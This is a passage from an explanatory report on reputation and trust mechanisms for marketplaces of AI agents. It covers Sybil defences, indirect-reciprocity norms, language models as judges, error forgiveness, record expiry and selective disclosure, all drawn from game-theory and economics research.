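*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit payments instead of ranking sellers. Each link carries a limited amount of trust, in dollars. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, and the system reserves that trust until the buyer reports back. A good report frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth the amount of the payment, while a bad report destroys the reserved trust. If two honest agents extend $10 of trust each to a cheat and nobody else does, honest agents can lose at most $20 in total, however many identities the cheat has.

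In AgentValve, a new seller can buy its initial trust by paying an equal non-refundable fee. A cheat that pays $5 can then steal only $5, which just satisfies the condition on fabrication. Afterwards the limit grows with every satisfied customer, so a seller that has honestly delivered $500 worth of services can steal about $500 more. AgentValve therefore caps what an established agent can gain by cheating but does not deter it from cheating.

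An attacker could also pose as a buyer and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage to a fixed multiple of what the attacker has paid to honest sellers. Their system must start with a few agents that everyone assumes to be honest, so Douceur's argument still partly applies. Processing a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment.

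An honest newcomer gets a deposit back and loses only what the money would have earned. At 5% interest, a $553 deposit costs about $28 a year. The obstacle is having $553 to deposit. If the deposit only has to cover the business currently entrusted to the agent, a newcomer can start with a dollar and take on deals worth a dollar.

**Verified principals.** An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Verifying the principal's identity means a bad record can follow it to all of its agents, including those created for a single task. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends limiting influence on ratings per principal rather than per address. A newcomer with a verified owner needs no capital and inherits the owner's record. But verification takes time, reduces privacy, and excludes people without suitable documents. (Credentials that prove someone is a distinct person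 without revealing their identity would reduce the loss of privacy.) Ramji and colleagues object that a credential identifies an agent but doesn't measure the quality of its service. It also doesn't prevent two verified companies from praising each other.

| Remedy | What an honest newcomer pays | What a cheat can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | One or more rounds of unreturned help | Steal more than the dues are worth |
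| Payment-backed scores (Anduin) | No fee, but no score until a connected buyer tries it | Buy a top rank with large buyers cheaply, or cash in a real reputation |
| Exposure limits (AgentValve) | A non-refundable fee equal to its first credit, plus processing costs | Steal up to the trust it has earned |
| Deposit | Lost return on the locked money | Steal more than the deposit from many clients at once, if the deposit is fixed |
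| Verified principal | An identity check and some privacy | Trade praise with another verified owner, or set up a new company |

For the hospital and the clinic, verified principals are the easiest remedy, because both are already registered organisations and neither can easily reappear under another name. An anonymous agent on a single errand has no past record and no time to earn trust gradually. It can put down a deposit as large as the deal, or it can limit itself to asking its first partner to act first when the amount at stake is too small to be worth stealing.

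## Choosing who judges the recorded actions

Two agents can verify the same signed entries in a log and still disagree about who is good and whom to help. Theorists call a reputation *public* if everyone shares the same verdict on an agent, and *private* if each agent forms its own. In a community of 1,000 agents, public reputations are a list of 1,000 verdicts, while private reputations are a table of a million. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) calls this table an image matrix. The leading eight norms owe their good results to the assumption that reputations are public, which even a complete log doesn't guarantee, because it makes only the facts public.

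### One log, two verdicts

Suppose the broker's agent answers a request from the pharmacy six hours after the deadline. The clinic counts a late answer as a refusal. The pharmacy could still use the answer, so it counts the answer as help. Both apply the simple standing norm, under which an agent is judged bad only for refusing to help a good agent.

| Entry | The clinic's verdict | The pharmacy's verdict |
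|---|---|---|
| 1. The broker answers the pharmacy six hours late | broker bad | broker good |
| 2. The clinic refuses the broker | clinic good, refusal justified | clinic bad, refusal unjustified |
| 3. The pharmacy refuses the clinic | pharmacy bad, refusal unjustified | pharmacy good, refusal justified |

After three entries, the clinic and the pharmacy disagree about all three parties, although neither has misread an entry or broken the norm. If a laboratory that shares the clinic's reading then refuses the pharmacy, every agent that shares the pharmacy's reading will think badly of the laboratory too.

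Under simple standing, the clinic can end the dispute by helping anyone, because both sides will then agree that it is good. Stern-judging also condemns help for a bad recipient, so its followers can disagree about acts of help too.

In *We both think you did wrong*, Krellner and Han (2023) measure how often two agents agree about a third. If a share r of all opinions is favourable and opinions are independent, two agents agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is 82% when r is 0.9 and 52% when r is 0.6. They found that some norms produce more agreement than this even when everyone judges alone. For example, if a norm approves of help regardless of who receives it, all observers who saw the act correctly will agree about the helper.

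### How the leading eight norms fare

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight norms without shared verdicts. In their simulations, 50 players met at random as donors and recipients, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander had a 90% chance of seeing an interaction and a 5% chance of misreading one they saw. Players could follow the norm under test, always help or always refuse, and they tended to copy players who earned more.

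| Norm | Share of time players followed it | Share of time players always refused |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing (L2) | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Judging (L8) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| L1 | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Staying (L7) | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing (L3) | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Stern-judging (L6) | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The 50% for the judging norm is worthless, because its followers come to regard everyone as bad and never help. Only consistent standing, under which exactly one action in each situation earns or keeps a good reputation, competed successfully with defectors. But its average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%, because new errors occurred before earlier disagreements were resolved.

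Simple standing, L4, L5 and stern-judging all approve when a bad agent refuses another bad agent. Defectors can therefore earn good reputations by refusing each other. When a third of the players always refused, followers of these four norms regarded 31% to 50% of those defectors as good. Stern-judging followers' opinions also become random, so they cannot tell friends from defectors.

A 5% error rate may not be too pessimistic for a log, even though programs that read signed entries will seldom mistake a "yes" for a "no". The dispute over the late answer began without any misreading, and Hilbe and colleagues note that people on online platforms weigh the same information differently.

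### Publishing one verdict for everyone

Agents would agree again if a single body read the log and published a verdict on each of them. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models such a body as an institution of Q observers who each form an opinion of every agent. The institution calls an agent good if a large enough share of the observers does. A strict institution requires all of them to approve, while a tolerant one requires only one.

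With b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, they found an institution for each of four norms that produced high cooperation, and two observers were usually enough. Strict institutions worked best under simple standing and stern-judging. Tolerant ones worked best under image scoring and *shunning*, a norm that condemns anyone who meets a bad recipient, whether they help or refuse. Under those two norms, a single meeting with a bad agent can ruin a good agent's reputation, and tolerance stops the damage from spreading.

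Agents also need a reason to follow the institution. Under stern-judging with private opinions, each observer regards about half of all agents as good. A strict institution with many observers would then judge nearly everyone bad, so its first follower refuses to help almost anyone. That follower saves the cost of helping, and only half of its peers think worse of it. As more agents follow, more of them are judged good and start helping each other. The first follower of a tolerant institution helps nearly everyone, but half of its peers still think badly of it. Following a tolerant institution therefore spreads only if b is more than about 50 times c.

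Agents need an institution less if they judge a refusal to help by what the refusing agent believed about its partner. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call this empathy. An entry that contains a hash of the partner's record as the agent saw it would help others judge this way. But an agent could claim to think badly of every partner to avoid helping anyone.

Once nearly everyone follows the institution, an agent that trusts its own judgement does worse, because it will sometimes refuse to cooperate with a partner that the institution judges good, and the others will then refuse to cooperate with it. The same pressure would presumably keep agents following a mistaken or corrupt institution.

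An honest mistake by the institution does limited damage under simple standing and stern-judging. Everyone refuses the misjudged agent, but nobody loses standing for refusing it, so the mistake does not spread. Under image scoring and shunning, agents that refuse the misjudged agent look bad, and the mistake can spread unless the institution is tolerant.

Radzvilavicius and colleagues leave bribery out of their model. An agent would pay more for a false verdict under a harsher norm. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, a permanently excluded agent loses 2 units in each of 99 further rounds, so it would pay up to 198 units to avoid exclusion. If a bad agent can regain its standing by helping one good agent, it loses only the 3 units of help it misses in that round, so a false verdict is worth at most 3. Forgiving norms therefore reduce the incentive to bribe the judge over a single offence. A habitual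 defector would still pay up to 1 unit per round for permanent immunity, because it saves that much by never helping.

Capture is harder to detect than a bribe, because a captured institution can apply its rule consistently. For example, a marketplace whose own agents are often late could adopt a rule that excuses lateness. The best protection is to publish the rule along with the verdicts, so that any reader can apply the rule to the log and expose a false verdict. This does not work for questions of quality, such as whether a translation was good enough. For those, the observers could sign their verdicts and add them to the log, which puts their reputations at risk. *The social leverage effect* argues that reputation can also keep the people who run institutions honest, and cites Elinor Ostrom's observation that someone who catches a rule-breaker gains prestige as a protector of the commons.

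### Letting each reader look twice

Agents can also keep their own opinions but base them on more than one recorded action. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) models observers that follow a rule (q, M). An observer draws M of a partner's past actions at random, judges each by its norm, and calls the partner good if at least a share q of them were good. Under the rule (1/2, 2), called "look twice, forgive once", the observer checks two actions and calls the partner good if at least one was good.

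Michel-Mata and colleagues set b/c = 5, let 2% of intended acts of help fail, and let observers misjudge 2% of actions. The table applies their equations to a population where everyone uses the same rule.

| Rule | Favourable opinions, image scoring | Favourable opinions, stern-judging |
|---|---|---|
| Read one entry | 34% | 50% |
| Read two, both must be good | under 0.1% | 32% |
| Read two, one good entry is enough | 99.8% | 99.8% |

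Reading more entries without forgiving makes matters worse, because the observer has more chances to find a mistake. With forgiveness, an agent that always tries to help looks bad in about 4% of its entries, but two randomly chosen entries both look bad only about 0.15% of the time. An agent that never helps passes only if the observer misjudges at least one of the two entries, which happens about 4% of the time. So two entries are enough to tell the two agents apart.

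The rule repairs image scoring because one bad entry for refusing an offender doesn't ruin an agent's reputation. It repairs stern-judging because two observers who disagree about one recipient will usually agree about the other. Michel-Mata and colleagues report cooperation above 99.8% under all four norms they tested, measured as how often agents are willing to help. Since 2% of attempts fail, recipients receive help about 97.8% of the time.

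The result has limits:

- A few agents that look twice cannot invade a population of defectors, so they have to be common from the start.
- They earn only about 0.001 units per round more than agents that help everyone, too little to matter much in a small population with random fluctuations.
- An agent that refuses one request in ten at random does better than they do. It saves about 0.10 units per round and loses only about 0.08, because two bad entries rarely come up together. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that a mixture of tolerant and strict observers can keep such agents out.

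When agents could choose how many entries to read, the population usually settled on the smallest number available, as long as it was at least two. This is surprising because reading was free in the model. It happened because agents that read more entries were generous to those that read fewer.

Suppose everyone uses image scoring and reads four entries, of which two must be good. They refuse each other about 0.024% of the time. A newcomer that reads only two entries is more often misled by chance and refuses them 0.155% of the time. It gains about 0.0013 units per round by helping less often. Because the others read four of its entries, its additional refusals rarely change their decisions. They refuse it 0.026% of the time, so it loses only about 0.0001 units. The newcomer therefore earns more, and others copy it.

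Observers that read more entries can survive when errors are very common or b is very much larger than c. When Michel-Mata and colleagues let strictness vary as well, observers that looked twice typically coexisted with stricter ones that read more. The practical lesson for a log of agents' actions is that most readers can check a few random entries instead of the whole history. The reader has to pick the entries, though, because an agent can always find one good entry to show.

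The rule also works when agents follow different norms. When some agents used image scoring and others stern-judging, populations of discriminators still cooperated more than 97.5% of the time, even if nobody changed norms. Both norms judge actions toward good recipients the same way, and a second look often settles the remaining disagreements. A related approach replaces verdicts of good or bad with a running score. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that privately kept scores can also stabilise cooperation when information is noisy.

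### Averaging private opinions

A third arrangement lets every agent judge for itself and then combines the judgments. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, express opinions as numbers between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Agents exchange opinions and replace each one with an average of everyone's. If the clinic rates the broker 0 while the pharmacy and the broker itself rate it 1, all three then rate it 2/3. Agents that give their own opinion an extra weight θ take longer to agree, because each exchange multiplies the remaining disagreement by θ. With θ = 0.5, three exchanges reduce it to an eighth.

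Agreement alone does not sustain cooperation. Mun and colleagues find that when observers make small errors, only four of the leading eight norms keep cooperation stable: L1, simple standing, L4 and staying. Under all four, a good agent remains good after helping a bad one. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies this verdict as the key to how fast a norm recovers from a single disagreement. Under the other four, average opinion settles at about 0.65 (consistent standing), 0.62 (L5), 0.5 (stern-judging) and 0 (judging).

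This nearly reverses the ranking by Hilbe and colleagues, in which consistent standing came first and simple standing almost vanished. The studies use different tests: Mun and colleagues consider a society in which everyone already follows the same norm, whereas Hilbe and colleagues add players who always refuse. Only L1 and staying keep cooperation stable in the first test and survive to a noticeable extent in the second, though defectors prevailed most of the time against both norms. Mun and colleagues also find that players with slightly different norms can enter the population without earning less than those who follow the original, so the shared norm may drift.

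Simulations by Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024), summarised by the University of Zurich, suggest that it is better to average judgements from a smaller circle than from everyone. Players who relied mainly on private information kept defectors out but cooperated little. Populations became stable and prosperous when players followed their own experience or the recommendations of friends. For AI agents, a small circle also offers some protection against Sybil identities, which could outvote everyone else if each identity counted equally in a global average.

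### Language models as judges

Many agents will ask a language model whether a partner's conduct was acceptable, and models differ in their answers. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 43,200 prompts in which a donor helps or refuses to help a recipient, for instance with money or food. Each prompt specified whether the model already had a good or bad opinion of the recipient. The models then judged whether the donor was good or bad.

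Nearly all the models rated helping good recipients as good and refusing them as bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. Most rated helping them as good, but some of these also rated refusal as good, as simple standing does, while others rated refusal as bad, as image scoring does. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

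Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players that all used one norm, with b/c = 5 and public reputations. Cooperation was about 96% for norms near stern-judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation with public reputations but almost none with private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which resembles image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but the rate fell little when reputations became private. So the model that supports the most cooperation when a central institution judges may support the least when agents judge separately.

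If the clinic refuses a known offender, an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B would approve of the refusal and one built on Claude 3.5 Haiku would usually disapprove. From then on, the first agent would help the clinic and the second would refuse to. Unlike the dispute over the late answer, which required a borderline case, this disagreement can arise at every justified refusal. Newer versions in most model families had moved from image scoring toward simple standing, so an update could also change an agent's opinion of its partners even with no new entries in the log.

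Nearly all the models were also influenced by the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more by the context of the interaction. Identifying agents by number in the log removes the influence of names but not of context.

Instructions can shift the verdicts, but not always in a useful direction. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved toward image scoring. In the simulations with public reputations, image scoring produced less cooperation than simple standing, the norm that many models were already close to.

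All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may judge differently. Pires and colleagues also did not simulate populations in which agents used different models. The closest evidence is the mixed-norm result of Michel-Mata and colleagues, but their observers applied fixed norms and made random errors. A language model's errors may instead depend on the wording of an entry and recur each time the model judges it, in which case a second look would help less.

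### Matching the judge to the market

If the entries leave no room for interpretation, agents do not need a judge with discretion. They can agree on a norm, write it as a short program, and each run the same version on the same entries. They then all reach the same verdicts, and there is no official to bribe. The norm has to define borderline cases in advance, such as how late an answer may be before it counts as a refusal. Stern-judging is a good choice here because agents cannot disagree about who is bad, but it becomes the most dangerous norm if some agents lack entries or run an older version.

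A small institution is preferable when someone has to assess quality and the harm from a wrong verdict far outweighs the effort of a review. It needs at least two independent observers, and its members should not compete with the agents they judge. A language model could do part of this work if the institution uses the same fixed version for every agent and records the model's findings as signed entries.

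"Look twice, forgive once" suits open markets where no single body has everyone's trust and agents use different norms or models. It requires partners with at least two entries, so it cannot help with newcomers. It also requires that most agents already use it. Averaging makes sense among a limited number of verified principals that regularly deal with the same partners, if their norm does not penalise helping a bad agent.

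For the hospital and the clinic, a program can decide whether the hospital answered in time. To decide whether an answer of 9 days was an honest estimate, someone has to compare it with what the hospital knew, and the hospital and clinic would do better to name that person before they disagree.

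## Allowing for errors, forgiving and deleting old entries

Even under a clear norm, honest agents end up with bad entries. In an *execution error*, the hospital's agent tries to answer the clinic but loses its connection, so the log records a refusal nobody chose. In a *recording error*, the answer arrives but the log's software files it under the wrong request. The clinic can prove a recording error by producing the signed answer. An execution error leaves no such proof, so readers of the log must decide how many failures they will tolerate.

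### How fast honest agents collect marks

Suppose an agent always tries to cooperate but fails in 2% of its interactions, and each failure leaves a mark on its record. It collects its third mark after 150 interactions on average. Someone who deals with a stranger once a week would take almost three years to reach 150 interactions, but an agent that completes one every two seconds takes five minutes. After 10,000 interactions, the agent can expect 200 marks. A lifetime limit like GrimK's therefore eventually excludes every agent that stays active long enough.

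Readers could instead look at the share of an agent's interactions that failed, but this is too lenient on agents with long histories. If the limit is 5%, an agent with 10,000 interactions and 200 marks can refuse 315 partners in a row without exceeding it.

A *rolling window* counts only the latest entries, so old marks drop out as new entries arrive. In a window of 100, the honest agent has two marks on average. The table shows how often an agent is over the limit if its failures are independent.

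| Failure rate | More than 5 marks in the last 100 | More than 17 marks in the last 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (honest) | 1.5% of the time | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 94% |
| 10% | 94% | nearly always |

The longer window separates honest agents from careless ones much better, but each mark also stays on the record five times as long.

A deliberate cheat does better than the table suggests, because it can read its own record. It cheats until it has five marks in the last 100 entries, then cooperates until the oldest mark drops out of the window. If it never fails by accident, it can cheat 5 partners in every 100 forever, or 3.4 in every 100 under the longer window. It can also choose to cheat on the largest deals. If 95 deals are worth $1 each and five are worth $100 each, a seller that delivers only on the small ones keeps 84% of the buyers' money and still passes. Anyone reading the record should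 therefore weight each mark by the amount at stake.

Real failures also come in clusters. An agent that handles one request every two seconds fails 300 times in a ten-minute outage, enough to fill the shorter window three times over. If readers count an outage as a single mark, a cheat can betray everyone it deals with for ten minutes and receive only one mark. Letting agents post a signed notice that they are offline is safer, because partners that see it can take their requests elsewhere.

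An excluded agent also needs a way to produce new entries. In a market for favours, it can do this by helping others, even while nobody helps it. A seller's record, though, changes only when someone buys, so a seller over the limit would stay over it forever unless its window counts days instead of entries.

### Forgiveness that everyone can see

A tolerance threshold is the number of marks that readers accept. Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, simulated such thresholds on a grid where each player deals with its eight neighbours. A discriminator rates each of a partner's last M actions 1 for good or 0 for bad. It averages these ratings, gives the latest action an extra weight w, and helps if the resulting score is above the threshold. If three of the last five actions were good, including the latest, the score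 is w + (1 − w) · 3/5, or 0.8 when w is one half.

How tolerant a reader should be depends on the norm. Higher thresholds reduced cooperation under most of the norms tested but raised it under simple standing, probably because simple standing condemns only refusals to help a cooperator, so a strict reader rejects few innocent players. By an approximate calculation, discriminators overcome defectors under image scoring when b is more than 2c and the threshold is below about one half.

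Readers can also forgive at random. In *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of doing this when each player keeps its own opinions. With *generous judgement*, an observer sometimes rates a player good who would be bad under its norm. With *generous action*, a player keeps its bad opinion but sometimes helps anyway. In one test with 90 players, a third followed L1 (one of the leading eight norms), a third always helped and a third never helped. Observers misread 5% of actions.

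| Kind of generosity | L1 players who think each other bad | L1 players who think a defector good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Generous judgement, 5% of the time | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Generous action | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judgement made both numbers worse. If the clinic forgives the broker and the pharmacy does not, the clinic will think the pharmacy is wrong to keep refusing the broker, which creates a new dispute between two honest agents. Generous action avoids this because it doesn't change opinions, but it helped only in a few cases and never led to full cooperation. "Look twice, forgive once" does better because it forgives only agents that have a good entry, which defectors rarely have.

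The disagreement disappears if everyone forgives the same failures, which a shared log makes possible. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, analyse a rule of this kind. Two agents work on a joint task, which succeeds with probability p if both cooperate and always fails if either defects. Others see only each agent's record of successes and failures and a random number drawn for each task.

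Agents in good standing cooperate only with each other. After a failure, both partners permanently lose their good standing if the random number is below a cutoff φ, and otherwise keep it. The cutoff is just high enough to deter cheating. With g = 0.5, a 2% failure rate and δ = 0.99, φ is 0.54%, so only about one failure in 186 leads to exclusion. An agent that cheats gains 0.5 and raises its chance of exclusion by 0.53 percentage points. If excluded, it would lose about 95 units of future benefit, so its expected loss is also 0.5.

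The agents must not be able to influence the random number. A number published after the entry is in the log would work. A hash of the entry would be a poor choice, because the partners could reword the entry until the number suited them.

### What errors cost a community of strangers

Fudenberg and Wolitzky also calculate how well any such community can do. They consider only equilibria in which two partners never settle for mutual defection when both would be better off cooperating. The share of agents in good standing is then at most

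μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p].

Both agents are in good standing in a fraction μ² of meetings, so the community's average payoff is μ² of what constant cooperation would bring. If p is below 4g/(1 + g)², or g is above 1, there is no cooperation. A fixed pair of patient agents can reach an average payoff of 1 − g(1 − p)/p on the same scale. The table gives both results, and a third for communities where agents can refuse to deal with each other.

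| Tasks that fail despite good faith | Strangers, g = 0.1 | Strangers, g = 0.5 | Strangers who can decline, g = 0.5 | Fixed pair, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 97.5% | 69.4% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| 12% | 96.9% | 0% | 86.8% | 93.2% |

Strangers lose more than fixed pairs because their failures spread. When an agent in good standing meets one in bad standing, it defects and the task fails. The failure goes on the first agent's record and may put it in bad standing too. In a fixed pair, a failure affects only the two partners. Letting agents decline tasks stops the spread, because readers of the record can tell a declined task from a failed one. The strangers' payoff is then the square of the fixed pair's, since two agents must be in good standing independently of each other.

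A larger gain from defecting, g, has a similar effect to a higher failure rate. It requires a larger threat, so more of the honest agents whose tasks fail by accident must lose their standing. At g = 0.5, the value for a favour with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation collapses once more than one task in nine fails. At g = 0.1, the same failure rate reduces the benefit by about 3%.

Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities of strangers are best suited to low-stakes dealings and fixed partnerships to high-stakes ones. They assume, as is common, that the temptation to defect grows faster than the value of cooperating as stakes rise, though they know of no direct evidence for this. The formula depends on g rather than the size of the deal. A favour with b = 1.1 and c = 1 is small, but its g is 10, far more than this rule can support.

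In theory, strangers could sometimes do as well as fixed pairs if agents in good standing kept cooperating with those in bad standing, and agents in bad standing defected only on each other. But two agents in bad standing would both gain by cooperating instead, and AI agents that can negotiate before they act would probably notice this.

All these losses also depend on the log not showing who caused a failure. If each party signs for its own action, readers can avoid lowering the innocent partner's standing.

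### Corrections and restitution

Nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log, but either party can add another that refers to it. If the clinic finds the hospital's answer under the wrong request, it signs a correction, and the program that computes standings treats the earlier refusal as void. Refusals that other agents based on the mistaken entry should stay justified, because those agents acted on what they could see. This is another reason for each entry to include a hash of the partner's record as the agent saw it.

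Execution errors call for restitution. The hospital's agent could answer late, or pay the clinic the 3 units it lost, and the clinic would then sign that the matter is closed. A cheat can use the same procedure, but it pays 3 units after saving only 1 by refusing. If its victims complain about a fraction q of its refusals, it expects to pay 3q per refusal, so cheating is unprofitable when q is above one third, which is again c/b.

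The payment for clearing a mark has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, where a single mark means permanent exclusion, the clinic could demand nearly all the future benefit the hospital's agent would lose. The clinic could also refuse to sign out of spite, so proof of payment should be enough to clear the mark.

### When a bad mark has an expiry date

The simplest way to forgive is to stop counting entries once they reach a certain age. In markets where one side has to trust the other, this can destroy the incentive to behave well. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, explain the problem using loans, but a buyer that pays an agent in advance is in the same position as the lender.

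In each period, a lender meets a borrower it will never meet again and decides whether to lend. If the borrower repays, each gains 1. If the borrower defaults, it gets 1 + g and the lender loses l. With a small probability λ, the borrower cannot repay, and outsiders cannot tell this from a deliberate default. Lenders see exactly what the borrower did in each of the last K periods and nothing earlier.

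Suppose g = 2, λ = 2%, δ = 0.9 and K = 3, and lenders refuse anyone who has defaulted in the last three periods. Good standing is worth about 9.53 repaid loans to a borrower, and three periods of exclusion reduce this by 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The loss begins one period later, and 2% of the time the borrower would have defaulted anyway, so choosing to default costs it

0.9 × 0.98 × 0.271 × 9.53 = 2.28.

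The gain from defaulting is 2, so a borrower with a clean record repays. The arrangement nevertheless falls apart in three steps:

1. Take a borrower in its last period of exclusion. The old default will drop out of view next period whatever the borrower does now. If someone lends to it, it faces the same choice as a borrower with a clean record, so it repays.
2. Lenders can see the date of the default and work this out. A loan to this borrower is profitable, so they make it, and exclusion now lasts only two periods.
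3. Two periods of exclusion cost a defaulter only 1.62, which is less than the 2 it gains. Borrowers with clean records now default too, and lenders stop lending to anyone.

With a longer window, the same reasoning removes the last period of punishment, then the one before it, and so on until the punishment is too short to deter anyone. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that when lenders see exact histories of any finite length, the only equilibrium that survives small random differences in players' payoffs has no loans. Nobody can discipline the lenders either, because future borrowers have no reason to care whom a lender trusted before.

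### Hiding the date

Bhaskar and Thomas's remedy is to show lenders only a flag, which is "bad" if the borrower has defaulted in the last K periods and "good" otherwise. A borrower with a bad flag still knows how long it has until the flag clears. The table uses the same numbers as before and shows what each such borrower would do with a loan.

| Periods of exclusion left | Gain from defaulting | Loss from defaulting | Choice |
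|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.28 | repays |
| 2 | 2 | 1.44 | defaults |
| 3 | 2 | 0.68 | defaults |

A default resets the clock to three periods. This is a heavy loss for a borrower that is almost clear, but not for one that has just begun its exclusion. Lenders cannot tell these borrowers apart. All three groups are equally large, so a lender expects a flagged borrower to repay one time in three. Lending to it is unprofitable if

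1/3 < l/(1 + l),

which means l > 0.5. The flag thus keeps lenders away from all defaulters, including those that would have repaid, and the punishment holds.

If l is smaller, a longer flag still works, because the share of flagged borrowers that would repay shrinks toward zero as K grows. The three-period flag can also work if lenders sometimes lend to flagged borrowers at random. Many of these borrowers default and restart their exclusion, so the flagged group becomes riskier and other lenders have less reason to lend to it. Borrowers do well under this arrangement, but lenders may earn little. A small application fee also helps. Borrowers that intend to default gain more from a loan than those that intend to repay, so they are more eager to apply, and lenders become suspicious of any flagged applicant.

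A fully inspectable log lets anyone compute when a mark will lapse. Temporary punishment can still work if the log keeps everything. In Bhaskar and Thomas's benchmark with unlimited memory, lenders exclude a defaulter for a fixed number of periods, and a default during that time does not count against the borrower. An excluded borrower that received a loan would therefore certainly default, so nobody lends to it. To apply this rule, a lender needs the complete history, because whether an old default counts depends on whether it happened during an earlier exclusion, which may depend on the default before that.

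For loans and purchases, readers should therefore see either the whole history or only a flag. A rolling window of exact, dated entries works worse than either. The hospital's unpaid favours are less exposed to this problem, because helpers don't profit from helping an agent whose mark is about to lapse and so aren't tempted to end its punishment early.

### What happens when credit bureaus forget

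Credit records are the largest system in which bad entries expire. In the United States, a Chapter 7 bankruptcy stays on a person's record for ten years and a Chapter 13 bankruptcy for seven. Of 113 countries with credit bureaus, 90% limit how long the bureaus may report bad information.

Elul and Gottardi (2007), in *Bankruptcy*, study whether such limits make sense when some borrowers are riskier than others and the risky ones can choose how much effort to make. Forgetting defaults weakens the incentive to make an effort before a default, because failure has milder consequences. After a default, forgetting usually helps, because a borrower with a clean record again has something to protect. They find that the best law requires some forgetting if borrowers are patient enough and low effort is not too wasteful. They also find that the government has to enforce it, because no lender would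 forget voluntarily.

The best length of time to keep old entries is unknown. A summary by the American Economic Association cites Swedish research suggesting that a couple of years could be enough, compared with the ten years that bankruptcies can stay on credit reports in the United States.

When bureaus delete entries, the market loses information. Bhaskar and Thomas cite a 2004 study by Musto and two from 2016, all of which found that credit scores and access to credit jump when the flag disappears. In one of the 2016 studies, the rise in scores corresponded to a fall in estimated default risk from 32% to 29%. Borrowers are unlikely to have become that much more reliable within one quarter, so lenders must have lost information they had been using and could not replace.

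*Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, considers sellers whose quality changes over time, as an agent's does when its owner replaces the model behind it. If average quality is low, unlimited records always make the market break down, but deleting records in the right way can keep trade going. Buyers and sellers do best when positive records are kept for a short time and negative ones for a long time, but not forever. A window of 100 entries that treats praise and complaints alike would be too simple for such a market.

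### Expiry when anyone can keep a copy

A credit bureau can delete a bankruptcy because it holds the file and a court can punish it for keeping the record. The operator of a shared log can also delete the text of an entry and keep its hash, and every proof for the other entries will still work. But witnesses, auditors and ordinary readers may have downloaded the text, and anyone with a copy can still prove it is genuine by showing that it matches the hash, which makes the copy more damaging than a rumour. A legal right to erasure binds the operator but is hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous readers.

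Expiry can still work as a rule about which entries count. Suppose the shared norm is to ignore marks older than a year, and every refusal has to link to the entry that justifies it. An agent that refuses the broker over a two-year-old mark can still read that mark but cannot validly cite it, so its refusal counts as unjustified and it loses standing. This works for favours, where both the request and the refusal are recorded, but not for purchases, because a buyer can avoid the broker by going elsewhere without giving a reason.

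Whether buyers would want to look at old entries depends on what caused the failures. In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, all borrowers are alike and default because of bad luck or temptation, so even lenders with a perfect memory have no reason to hold an old default against a borrower that has served its exclusion. In Elul and Gottardi's model, some borrowers are riskier than others, and an old default helps identify them. An AI agent's failure is closer to the first case if its owner has since replaced the model, and closer to the second if it is a repeated fault in software that is still running.

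The only sure way to keep buyers from using old entries is never to publish them and to show only a flag computed from the hidden entries. But each agent still has its own signed entries. An agent one period away from a clean record could use them to prove to a lender when it defaulted and get a loan, so the punishment works only if agents cannot prove more about themselves than the flag shows.

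## Deciding whether agents may withhold parts of their history

An agent that holds its own signed entries can show a partner some of them and withhold the rest. A market could forbid this or permit it to protect privacy. Under certain conditions the choice makes no difference, because agents disclose everything even when they are allowed to withhold entries.

### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose a third of agents cooperated in 90% of their past interactions, a third in 60% and a third in 30%. Each agent can prove its record or stay silent, and it wants its partner's estimate of its cooperation rate to be as high as possible.

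At first, a partner assumes a silent agent has the average record, 60%. Agents with a 90% record therefore do better by disclosing. The agents still silent have records of 60% or 30%, so the partner's estimate for a silent agent drops to 45%, and agents with 60% disclose too. The partner then assumes that any silent agent has a 30% record, so agents with that record gain nothing by staying silent.

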